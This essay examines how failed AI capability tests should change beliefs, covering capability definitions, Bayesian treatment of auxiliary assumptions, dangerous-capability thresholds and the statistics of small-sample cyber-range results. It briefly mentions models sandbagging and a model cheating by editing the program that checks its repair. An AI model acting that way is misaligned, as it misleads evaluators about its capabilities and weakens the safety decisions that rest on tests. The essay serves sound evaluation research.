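# How failed predictions and failed tests should change what we believe an AI model can do

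## Capabilities, predictions and tests

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test AI models to find out what they can do. Most are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, computer code or commands to other software. People use the results to forecast AI progress and to decide whether a model is safe to release. Sometimes a model fails a test that someone expected it to pass. The model may be unable to do the task, but the test may also be flawed, or the model may have failed by chance. Anyone who reads the result has to decide how much to change their beliefs about what the model can do.

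Take an invented case. A developer says that its new model can repair a certain kind of bug in a mid-sized software project. It does not say how often. An outside tester gives the model one such project and five attempts, and all five fail. Several explanations fit:

- The model cannot do the task, and the developer was wrong.
- The prompt, meaning the written instructions that the tester gave the model, left out something essential, such as which version of the programming language the project uses.
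- A tool broke. Perhaps the model wrote a correct repair each time and the program that should have saved it crashed.
- Five attempts were too few. A model that succeeds four times in five will almost never fail five times running, but one that succeeds once in five will do so about a third of the time.
- The model never made a real attempt. It refused the request, or it handed back an empty file.

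The fourth explanation is possible only because the developer left out the success rate. A usable claim that a model can or cannot do a task specifies the model, the task and the success rate. The broken tool and the bad prompt are failures of auxiliary assumptions, which are all the things other than the capability claim that must be true for the predicted result to follow.

The score is zero out of five whichever explanation is right. Real benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a common scoring rule) have the same problem. In *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a set of spatial-reasoning tasks, one failed answer was a sequence of labels that was right except at a single borderline position. Another task asked for a Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining points into triangles. The model called the problem computationally infeasible and returned an empty answer, which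 is almost no evidence about whether it can triangulate. The scores could not distinguish a near miss from an empty answer, so the researchers had a second language model read the failed attempts and sort them by type.

### What it takes to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a "conditional analysis" of capability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try".

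Harding and Sharadin reach their definition by rejecting simpler ones. A single success is not enough for a capability, because a program that picks every word at random will eventually produce any given answer, and so would have nearly every capability. The success has to be reliable. It is also not enough that the model reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, which Harding and Sharadin take to be the working view among practitioners. Their counterexample is a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen all of these vases before and memorised the labels. He could not judge an unfamiliar vase. Similarly, a language model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer to 23 + 34, but nobody would call that addition.

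The word "try" is meant to exclude such cases, and it does not require a model to have intentions. For Harding and Sharadin, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They suggest checking whether the output changes when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters for X. If the model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should alter the answer, while writing "plus" instead of the symbol should not. A model can try and fail, and only those failures count against it. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to discard outputs that are not attempts before calculating a success rate. They add that the result deserves less trust when few attempts remain.

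The analysis has trouble with a model that developers have trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could get it to try to produce it. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin discuss this case, which they regard as hypothetical for now, and point to a possible amendment requiring that the model also have some action practically available to it that would lead to success.

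The definition also has to specify what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin include only the trained network, meaning its architecture and its parameters (the numbers that training sets). They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the procedure that selects each next word, any tools and any content filter. They admit that this is largely a convention, and that very elaborate surrounding software may deserve to count as part of a new model. But the convention affects whether a test result applies to the model or to the product built around it. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the filtered product would lack the harmful capability, but the model inside it would still have it.

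A capability is something a model would reliably succeed at when given the task under suitable conditions. Performance is what the model did on a particular occasion, and it is only evidence of capability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that a student can pass a test by cheating without knowing the material, or know the material and fail because of nerves. They complain that researchers studying language models apply this lesson almost exclusively to successes, and take failures to show that the capability is missing.

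An earlier study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

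There has to be a limit on which conditions count as suitable, or every failure could be excused by appealing to a better prompt that nobody has written yet. A prompt that contains the answer is clearly unsuitable, and Harding and Sharadin's check for trying would rule it out, since the model would only be copying.

### A score rests on a theory

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument from single tasks to whole benchmarks. They argue that treating a score of 70% as a measure of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators rarely state theirs. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative and all errors as random noise. Item response theory, which underlies many modern school and admissions tests, assumes a hidden level of ability and accounts for the difficulty of each question. A third approach splits ability into separate skills.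 It gives each question a "slip" probability, the chance that someone with all the required skills still answers wrongly, and a "guess" probability, the chance that someone without them answers correctly.

To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 variations of each question. One model was equally accurate on the word category and sarcasm detection tasks, but its ability estimate from item response theory was lower for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

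Accuracy also depended on wording. Accuracy on a benchmark's original phrasing differed from the average over rephrasings by up to 15 percentage points, and whether the original phrasing helped or hurt depended on the model and the task. On questions about causation, two models scored below smaller models from the same families with the original phrasing but above them with the rephrasings.

These models had between one and seven billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. In a smaller trial with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and its "mini" version, the shifts were generally smaller, up to about eight points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. The 15-point figure therefore probably should not be applied to the strongest current models, but the argument about inference does not depend on it. Jo and Wilson also consider the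 reply that benchmarks are just engineering tools for quick comparison. They accept that use, but they think scores mislead when people use them in other settings without the assumptions behind them.

### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Testers usually cannot run the harmful task itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that nobody can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, so testers use proxies, such as a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. They can also run trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people do a difficult task with the model than without it.

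Developers use these evaluations to decide when to strengthen their safeguards. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that builds such tests, describes setting thresholds that trigger stricter security as a commonly given purpose of the tests. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Strong safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so a developer has reason to wait until a model needs them. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away the danger once there is a finished product to sell. Because nobody can test continuously, developers also set a warning level below the threshold as a safety buffer.

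A developer can benefit when its model fails a test for a dangerous capability, because it may then release the model with lighter safeguards. The developer therefore has less incentive to check whether a broken tool caused the failure than it would if the model had failed an ordinary coding benchmark. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that an evaluation that misses a dangerous capability at a critical level can lead to decisions with serious risks.

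The main protection against such a miss is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, retries or further training. Much of that work goes into the harness, the software around a model in a test. The harness provides tools and memory, sets limits, and controls which parts of a long task the model sees at each step (context handling). In the invented case, the harness is the program that shows the model the project's files, runs the commands it writes and stops it when time is up.

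*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one that promises elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave this commitment half marks because the policy listed techniques but offered no evidence that the developer would try as hard as someone who wanted to misuse the model.

The effect of elicitation varies by task and can be large. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by METR in which, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions. The paper concludes that a capability claim with no account of its elicitation describes only a test configuration. In its hypothetical example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, with reasoning switched off and no tools or web search. The study's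 abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that "AI" fails at it. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that such a study could not show whether a stronger model would have passed, and they do not claim that one would have.

### Why successes and failures weigh differently

If the model in the invented case had repeatedly repaired the bug, the question of whether it can do so would be nearly settled. A capability claim requires only one suitable set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds, and the tester would have found one.

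The exceptions are luck, leaked answers and cheating. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had largely memorised a well-known dataset of causes and effects, so its high score on that dataset was poor evidence of causal reasoning. In the coding case, a model might cheat by editing the program that checks its repair. Testers can check for luck by repeating the task, for leaked answers by writing new problems, and for cheating by reading the record of what the model did.

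Failure is harder to interpret than success because saying that a model cannot do something means it would fail under every suitable set of conditions, and a tester has tried only a few. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as a basic difference between mainstream AI research, which has to show what a system can do, and safety research, which has to show what it cannot be made to do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's own evaluation a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with a better harness or more computing power may get a better result. Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

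A failed test is evidence against a capability, but its weight depends on the test's sensitivity, the probability that the test shows the capability when the model has it. Suppose a developer claims that a model can repair a piece of software, and the model fails the test. If the tool for saving files was broken, the sensitivity was zero, and even five hundred failures would not be evidence against the claim. Repeating the test under the same conditions reduces the role of chance but does not correct for a bad prompt. If a human engineer had first completed the repair through the same harness, and the records showed the model making five serious attempts, most explanations other than a lack of ability would be ruled out, and the failures would count heavily against the claim. How much we should then doubt the claim also depends on how credible it was beforehand. Bayes' rule, a standard result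 in probability theory, combines that prior credibility with the weight of the failures.

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Luca Righetti holds that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe with respect to that risk, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This seems to be the opposite view of the asymmetry, but most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which capability is at issue. Passing a biology exam shows that a model can pass biology exams, but not that it could guide a novice through making a weapon. In his post *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti asks for tests that come closer to showing whether a model could do that.

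His confidence in failures makes sense for easy tests. A model that could guide a novice through the laboratory work should pass the exam easily, so a model that makes a real attempt and fails very likely can't provide that guidance. Passing a harder test is more alarming, but a model may fail it and still be able to do a good deal of harm, so failure is less reassuring.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti's view with that of Miotti and Wasil, who object to his assumption that policymakers must prove a model dangerous. They want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. Under that rule, a developer that reported its model had failed a test would also have to show that a model with the capability being tested would probably have passed.

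## Uranus and Mercury: what a failed prediction refutes

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers saw a planet move in a way that seemed to contradict Newton's theory. Each time, either the theory or an auxiliary assumption was wrong, and the observations did not show which.

Before 1846, Uranus was the most distant known planet. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity do not by themselves predict where a planet will be. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, lists some of the assumptions astronomers had to add: that no force except gravity acts on the planets, that the planets pull on one another only weakly compared with the Sun, and that the Sun is far heavier than any of them. They also assumed that there were seven planets. The orbit they calculated for Uranus did not match the one they observed. Two astronomers, Adams and Leverrier, kept Newton's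 laws and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated the mass and position an eighth planet would need to disturb Uranus in the observed way, and in September 1846 observers found Neptune 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from the predicted place.

The discrepancy for Mercury was much smaller. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slowly over time, and it was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Leverrier tried the method that had worked for Uranus. He proposed a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, with a mass and path that would explain the extra shift, but nobody could find it. In 1898 the astronomer Newcomb put the extra shift at 41.24 arcseconds per century, plus or minus 2.09, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. The error turned out to be in Newton's theory rather than in the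 list of planets. In 1915 Einstein proposed general relativity as a replacement, and it gives an extra shift of 42.89 arcseconds per century, within Newcomb's margin.

Keeping Newton's theory was reasonable in both cases. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, points out that the theory fitted many other observations, which any replacement would also have had to fit, while much less depended on there being exactly seven planets. Mercury's discrepancy was tiny and the same approach had just succeeded with Uranus, so a missing planet must have seemed even more likely. Sober thinks astronomers could not have known in advance from the data that the two cases would end differently. An evaluator is in Leverrier's position if broken tools caused all of her last few surprising failures. She has good reason to check the tools first, but the model may still be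 unable to do the task.

### Duhem's thesis and Quine's

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in the first years of the twentieth century that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only a group of them. Suppose that a hypothesis h and some auxiliary assumptions a together imply that we will observe something, and we do not observe it. Then h and a are not both true, but logic alone does not determine which to reject.

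Duhem's own example was an experiment on light. Newton's theory that light consists of particles predicted that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory predicted that it travels more slowly. The physicist Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and some of his contemporaries concluded that he had refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the prediction had come from the whole of Newton's optics, including assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists could have built a different particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to. Biot, the particle theory's main defender, had been adjusting such assumptions for years, but he stopped defending the theory after Foucault's result. Duhem thought that logic had not required Biot to stop, but that continuing would have shown a lack of "good sense".

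The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* cites Neptune and Vulcan as evidence that appealing to scientists' good sense offers little help in deciding what a failed prediction refutes. Duhem's own judgement is another example. He had written that even the law of gravity was provisional, yet in a wartime pamphlet of 1915 he rejected relativity as a product of the German mind's poor judgement.

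Duhem limited his thesis to physics, and Gillies doubts that it holds even for all of physics. Kepler's first law says that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If enough observed positions of a planet do not lie on such an ellipse, we can conclude that the law is false without further assumptions.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further in 1951. He held that we test all our beliefs against experience together, as a connected web, and that we could keep any one of them "come what may" by changing enough of the others. Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but goes there and sees none. She can give up the belief, or she can decide that she is on the wrong street, that brick looks different from what she thought, or that she is hallucinating. Quine considered some of these responses more sensible than others. He thought that people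 prefer the smallest change that restores agreement with experience, but he regarded this preference as a matter of psychology and convenience.

Philosophers often combine the two positions as the Quine-Duhem thesis, a name Gillies considers misleading because the positions differ so much. In its stronger form, the thesis implies that evidence can never count more heavily against h than against a. A failed AI test would then never be better evidence against the model's ability than against the prompt. Quine may be right about logic, but that doesn't show that evidence can't count more heavily against one belief than another, because evidence can make a belief improbable without contradicting it.

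### Calculating the effect of a failure

Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, proposed a way of dividing the blame with probabilities. Let h be a capability claim, such as "this model can repair this kind of bug", and let a be the statement that every auxiliary assumption holds: the prompt is adequate, the tools work, the model makes a real attempt and the scoring is correct. Suppose that if h and a are both true, the model will pass. (This sets aside bad luck, which can make a capable model fail a perfectly good test.)

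Before the test there are two ways for h to be true. Either h and a are both true, or h is true and a is false. A failure eliminates the first possibility, so all that remains of the probability of h is the part in which a is false:

P(h and not a) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h))

P(a|h) is the probability that the auxiliary assumptions hold if the capability claim is true. The total probability of everything that the failure has not eliminated is 1 − P(a|h)P(h). Dividing one by the other gives the posterior probability of the claim:

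P(h | failure) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

Bayes' rule gives the same formula if failure is certain whenever h or a is false. A capable model then passes exactly when the auxiliary assumptions hold, so P(a|h) is the test's sensitivity, s. The probability of failure is 1 − s if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so the overall probability of failure is P(h)(1 − s) + (1 − P(h)), which simplifies to 1 − sP(h). The probability of the claim after a failure is therefore P(h)(1 − s) / (1 − sP(h)). Equivalently, a failure multiplies the odds on the claim by 1 − s.

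Suppose the prior is 0.5, meaning we think the claim is as likely to be true as false. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, the posterior after a failure is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. With a sensitivity of 0.5 it is 0.33, and with a sensitivity of 0.2 it is 0.44, only slightly below the prior. The table also includes a claim we doubted from the start and one we were fairly sure of.

| Probability before the failure | After, sensitivity 0.2 | After, sensitivity 0.5 | After, sensitivity 0.9 |
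|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

So two people can agree about how good a test was, handle the evidence correctly, and still disagree about the model after it fails. If the test's sensitivity is 0.9, someone who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.9 ends up close to even odds, while someone who started at 0.5 now thinks the claim is probably false.

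The same calculation works for the auxiliary assumptions, with h and a exchanged. Suppose that h and a were independent, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 before the test. The failure lowers the probability of h to 0.09, but that of a only to 0.82. In general, whichever of the two had more support beforehand loses less. For Uranus, suppose the probability of Newton's theory was 0.95 and the probability that there were only seven planets was 0.6. With these invented figures, the discrepancy lowers the first to 0.88 and the second to 0.07, so it would have been reasonable to look for another planet.

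### Repeated failures with a shared flaw

Now suppose that the model fails three tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.5. If the possible faults in the tests are independent of one another, a capable model fails all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The probability of the claim then falls from 0.5 to 0.11, nearly as low as it would fall after one failure on a good test.

But suppose only the prompt might be wrong, and the tester used the same prompt all three times. There is a 50% chance that it leaves out something essential, in which case a capable model fails every time. Otherwise, a capable model passes every time. The probability that a capable model fails all three tests is therefore 0.5, the same as for a single test. The probability of the claim stays at 0.33, however many more times the model fails with that prompt.

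Most real sets of tests fall between these cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared prompt is bad and, separately, a 20% chance on each run that a tool crashes. One failure lowers the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.26, and three failures lower it to 0.17. Further failures can't lower it below one in six, because a bad prompt would explain them all.

Sober notes that the independence of repeated tests is itself an auxiliary assumption, as open to revision as any other. If the tests are not independent, three hundred failures may provide little more evidence than one. The number of runs matters less here than how many prompts, tools and scoring methods the testers tried. Prompts written by different people come closer to independence than one prompt run many times, although a fault in the scoring program would still affect all the results.

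### Where the probabilities come from

Strevens offered his formula as an alternative to a Bayesian treatment that the philosopher Jon Dorling published in 1979. Mayo (1996) sets out Dorling's numbers in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*. Dorling's example is another failed Newtonian prediction, of the rate at which the Moon's motion speeds up. The main theory, T, is the relevant part of Newton's theory, and the auxiliary assumption, A, is that friction from the tides is too weak to matter. Dorling gives T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent.

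He then asks how strongly a scientist would have expected the observed value in each case. If T and A are both true, the value is impossible. If A is true and T is false, the value has some very small probability, because no plausible rival to Newton's theory predicts it. If A is false, the value is fifty times as probable as in the second case, whether or not T is true. With these figures, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of the assumption about the tides falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

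Strevens objects that this standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution. The result depends mostly on the factor of fifty, and someone who doubts that evidence can single out the auxiliary assumption has no reason to grant that factor. Strevens's formula doesn't use it. With Dorling's priors, the formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78 and that of the assumption about the tides to 0.13. Most of the blame still falls on the assumption about the tides, but the split is much less lopsided than in the standard solution.

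The difference arises because the only information Strevens's formula takes from the observation is that T and A are not both true. Fitelson and Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited*, replied that Strevens relies on an idealisation that is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. The formula agrees with Bayes' rule only if the observed result is just as probable when h is true and a is false as when h is false. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two Bayesian solutions, also favours Dorling's.

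The idealisation is often harmless when the tester has only a score. A model that lacks the ability will almost certainly fail a hard coding task, and so will a capable model with a broken tool. But the idealisation breaks down once the tester looks at how the model failed. Suppose the test's only possible flaw is a broken tool for saving files, and the tool has a 50% chance of being broken whether or not the model is capable. From a prior of 0.5, the failure alone lowers the probability that the model is capable to 0.33. The tester then finds an error message in the log that appears in 90% of runs with a broken tool and in 1% of failed runs with a working one. Updating on that message with Bayes' rule raises the probability back to 0.50. The failure is therefore almost no evidence about the model, and a tester who used only the score would have lowered their estimate of the model's ability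 because of a fault in the harness.

So Fitelson and Waterman's criticism matters in practice for AI evaluations. The simple formula is adequate when a tester knows only whether the model passed or failed, but a tester who also has logs should use them.

Mayo, writing five years before Strevens, denies that Dorling's calculation solves the problem at all. If T and A are exchanged in Dorling's example, the same arithmetic leads to blaming Newton's theory instead of the assumption about the tides. In her view, Dorling has shown how a scientist with certain beliefs would distribute the blame, but not whether those beliefs were justified. She also distinguishes between finding a fault in an auxiliary assumption and failing to rule one out. Dorling's 0.003 amounts to a finding that tidal friction is strong enough to matter, although nobody in his example has investigated the tides. Mayo thinks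 the discrepancy alone supports only the weaker claim that blaming Newton's theory would be premature while the tides remain unchecked.

Mayo would rather have scientists test each auxiliary assumption separately. One of her examples is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Opponents were suspicious of this explanation because Eddington was known to support Einstein. According to Mayo, nobody treated his confidence in Einstein as evidence. People could examine the mirror whatever they thought of relativity, and the argument was based on a detailed analysis of the data, which showed that the mirror was at fault.

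*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) reaches a similar position from the work of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute theories. It argues that scientists can rate auxiliary assumptions by how well those assumptions have survived separate tests, and that these ratings guide practice just as well as the Bayesian approach.

Sober shares the worry about priors, and doubts that Newton's theory has an objective probability given that there are seven planets. He instead compares only likelihoods, meaning how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. He illustrates this with two invented test kits for tuberculosis, each tried on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without it. The first kit missed 3 of the people with tuberculosis and correctly cleared 998 of those without it. The second missed 10 and cleared 995. A negative result from the first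 kit is about 330 times as probable if the patient is healthy as if she has tuberculosis. With the second kit it is about 100 times as probable. A negative result is therefore strong evidence that she is healthy, whichever kit the clinic used, but much weaker evidence about which kit that was. Sober argues that one such case is enough to refute the strong thesis that evidence must bear equally on a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions.

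The makers knew how reliable their kits were because they had tried them on people whose condition they already knew. Galileo tested his telescope on distant ships and inscriptions on buildings before he reported moons around Jupiter. Evaluators check a harness the same way when they put a human engineer, or a model already known to be capable, through it first.

Sober's method suits capability tests better than it suits Newton's theory. It is hard to say what we should expect to see if Newton was wrong, because he could be wrong in countless ways, but a model that cannot do a task will nearly always fail it. The test's sensitivity, the probability that a model with the capability will pass, is harder to estimate. Thousands of people have tuberculosis, so a test for it can be checked on them, but for a new and dangerous capability there may be no model yet that certainly has it. Testers then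 have to calibrate on human experts or easier tasks and extrapolate, as Galileo did when he checked his telescope on ships and then trusted it on Jupiter. Sober grants that people at the time could reasonably doubt that step.

These approaches conflict less in practice than the philosophical dispute suggests. Sober's method measures how strongly a failure counts against a claim but not how probable the claim is afterwards, which someone deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate. Mayo's separate checks provide the information needed to use the formula. Suppose a tester first gives a 50% chance that everything in the harness works, so a failure leaves the probability of the claim at 0.33. She then checks the prompt, the tools and the scoring program, finds no fault, and raises that chance to 90%. The same failure now leaves the probability of the claim at 0.09, although she has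 not run the model again.

### When an excuse counts

An assumption is ad hoc when someone adds it only to save a claim and it predicts nothing else. Gillies's chapter gives an example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Under Newton's first law, a body keeps a constant velocity unless a force acts on it. If we saw a body speed up with no apparent force acting on it, we could always say that undetected molecules were pushing it. This would save the law, but we would learn nothing about molecules from it.

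Neptune was also first proposed to save a theory. Gershman (2019) observes that psychologists usually regard such rescues as a flaw in human reasoning, yet this one led to a discovery. The difference is that Adams and Leverrier predicted where astronomers should look for the planet. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal for the same reason. Astronomers could search for it, and when they could not find it, the proposal became less credible.

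The most common excuse for a failed AI test is that the tester prompted the model badly. This excuse implies a new prediction, that the same model will pass with a better prompt. Until someone tests that prediction, the excuse should not change the claim's probability. A sensitivity of 0.5 already allows for a bad prompt, which is why the failure lowered the probability to 0.33 rather than zero. A developer who raises the probability back towards 0.5 because the prompt may have been bad counts the same doubt twice.

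People can also excuse a failure by lowering their estimate of the test's sensitivity afterward. Suppose a developer says beforehand that the test has a 90% chance of detecting the capability if the model has it, then decides after the failure that the figure was really 20%. The claim's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.44, although nobody has learned anything about the model or the test. Sometimes the lower figure is right, as when the log shows a broken tool, but then the developer can produce the log to justify the change. Writing down the expected sensitivity before the test makes it easier to tell a justified change from an excuse.

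Suppose the tester rewrites the prompt and the new test has a sensitivity of 0.9. If the model passes, the excuse was correct and the claim is close to certain, unless the model was lucky or the new prompt gave the answer away. The tester can check for a leaked answer by giving the new prompt to a weaker model that cannot do the task, which should still fail. If the original model fails again, the claim's probability drops from 0.33 to about 0.05. A defender of the claim can blame the new prompt too, but must then say what is wrong with it and run the test a third time. If nobody can rerun the test, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model, the probability stays at 0.33, however plausible the complaint about the prompt.

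## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack: what few trials show

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company's computer network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. Two sets of ten attempts by one unchanged model would often differ by that much through luck, so these results don't show that the newer version was twice as good.

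The simulation, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a mock network on which people or models can practise attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model succeeds only if it completes all 32. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, came next with 16. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts each, and neither completed all 32 steps in any of them.

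AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains the May results and also gives 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had failed to complete it. Neither range had defenders working against the model, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could attack a well-defended network.

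### Three successes against six

A model's success rate on the range is the share of attempts it would complete if AISI could repeat the test indefinitely in the same setup. Three successes in ten attempts suggest a rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the ten attempts were repeated many times, intervals computed this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. A model with a rate of 7% would get three or more successes less than 3% of the time, and a model with a rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap heavily.

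The two versions had nine successes in twenty attempts, three for one and six for the other. An exact test shows that if those nine successes were divided at random between two groups of ten attempts, the split would be at least this uneven 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need between forty and fifty attempts with each version. In July it estimated that one full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so fifty attempts would cost about $4,250, though a newer model may cost more.

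The newer version may well be better, as AISI says, and its success on Cooling Tower is some further evidence. But if the earlier version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a gap of 0 to 3 is not conclusive either, because dealing out the successes at random would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time. The same calculation applies to The Last Ones, where the first Mythos Preview scored 3 and Opus 4.6 scored 0. If we count only completed attempts, AISI's April results do not reliably separate those two models. The newer version's score of 6 does separate it from Opus 4.6, since a gap of 6 to 0 would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

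### What zero out of ten leaves open

Opus 4.6 failed ten times out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 10% would do that about a third of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.35. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we look for the rate p at which ten straight failures have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

The solution is about 26%. AISI's ten failures therefore support the claim that Opus 4.6 does not usually complete The Last Ones in this setup, but not the claim that it never would.

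For longer runs of n failures and no successes, the upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The rule slightly overstates the bound at ten attempts and is very close from about thirty.

| Attempts, all failures | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
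|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | practically zero | 5% |

Whether a 10% success rate matters depends on how the claim will be used. A company would not rely on an assistant that finished one job in ten. But an attacker who could try ten times would succeed at least once 65% of the time, if failed attempts didn't make later ones harder. On a real network, the first failure could alert the defenders, which might make later attempts much harder.

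Researchers disagree about what to call a task that a model has failed many times. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of three to define incapability. After 128 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%, and the paper classes any task with a lower success rate as one the model effectively cannot do. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same bound but describes such problems only as "unreached" at that number of attempts.

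Their own data support the cautious wording. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 60 problems from a mathematics competition and drew 128 answers to each. It never solved 25 of them. When they drew another 128 answers from the same model, with no training in between, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. We should expect roughly this result if the model's success rate on some of the problems was a fraction of a percent. If it solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, it will fail all 128 tries about half the time.

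### What partial progress adds

Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, which is more informative than the fact that it never finished. A model that gets halfway through a network attack has working tools and is making a serious attempt, which rules out some explanations for failure other than lack of ability. But until April no model had finished The Last Ones, so nobody could tell from the models' scores alone whether a mistake in the range made some late step impossible. The first Mythos Preview's three successes showed that there was no such mistake, which made Opus 4.6's earlier failures better evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do.

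Partial progress also helps show how far a model is from succeeding. If every step has to go right, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of completing each step. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time and will probably fail all of 128 attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. They trained small models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The product of the step rates predicted success on the chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

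With 32 steps the effect is much stronger. Suppose all steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that completes each step 90% of the time would finish 3% of its attempts, and would score 0 out of 10 about 70% of the time. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. A model that scores zero can therefore come shortly before one that scores six, so a zero is a poor guide to what the next model will do.

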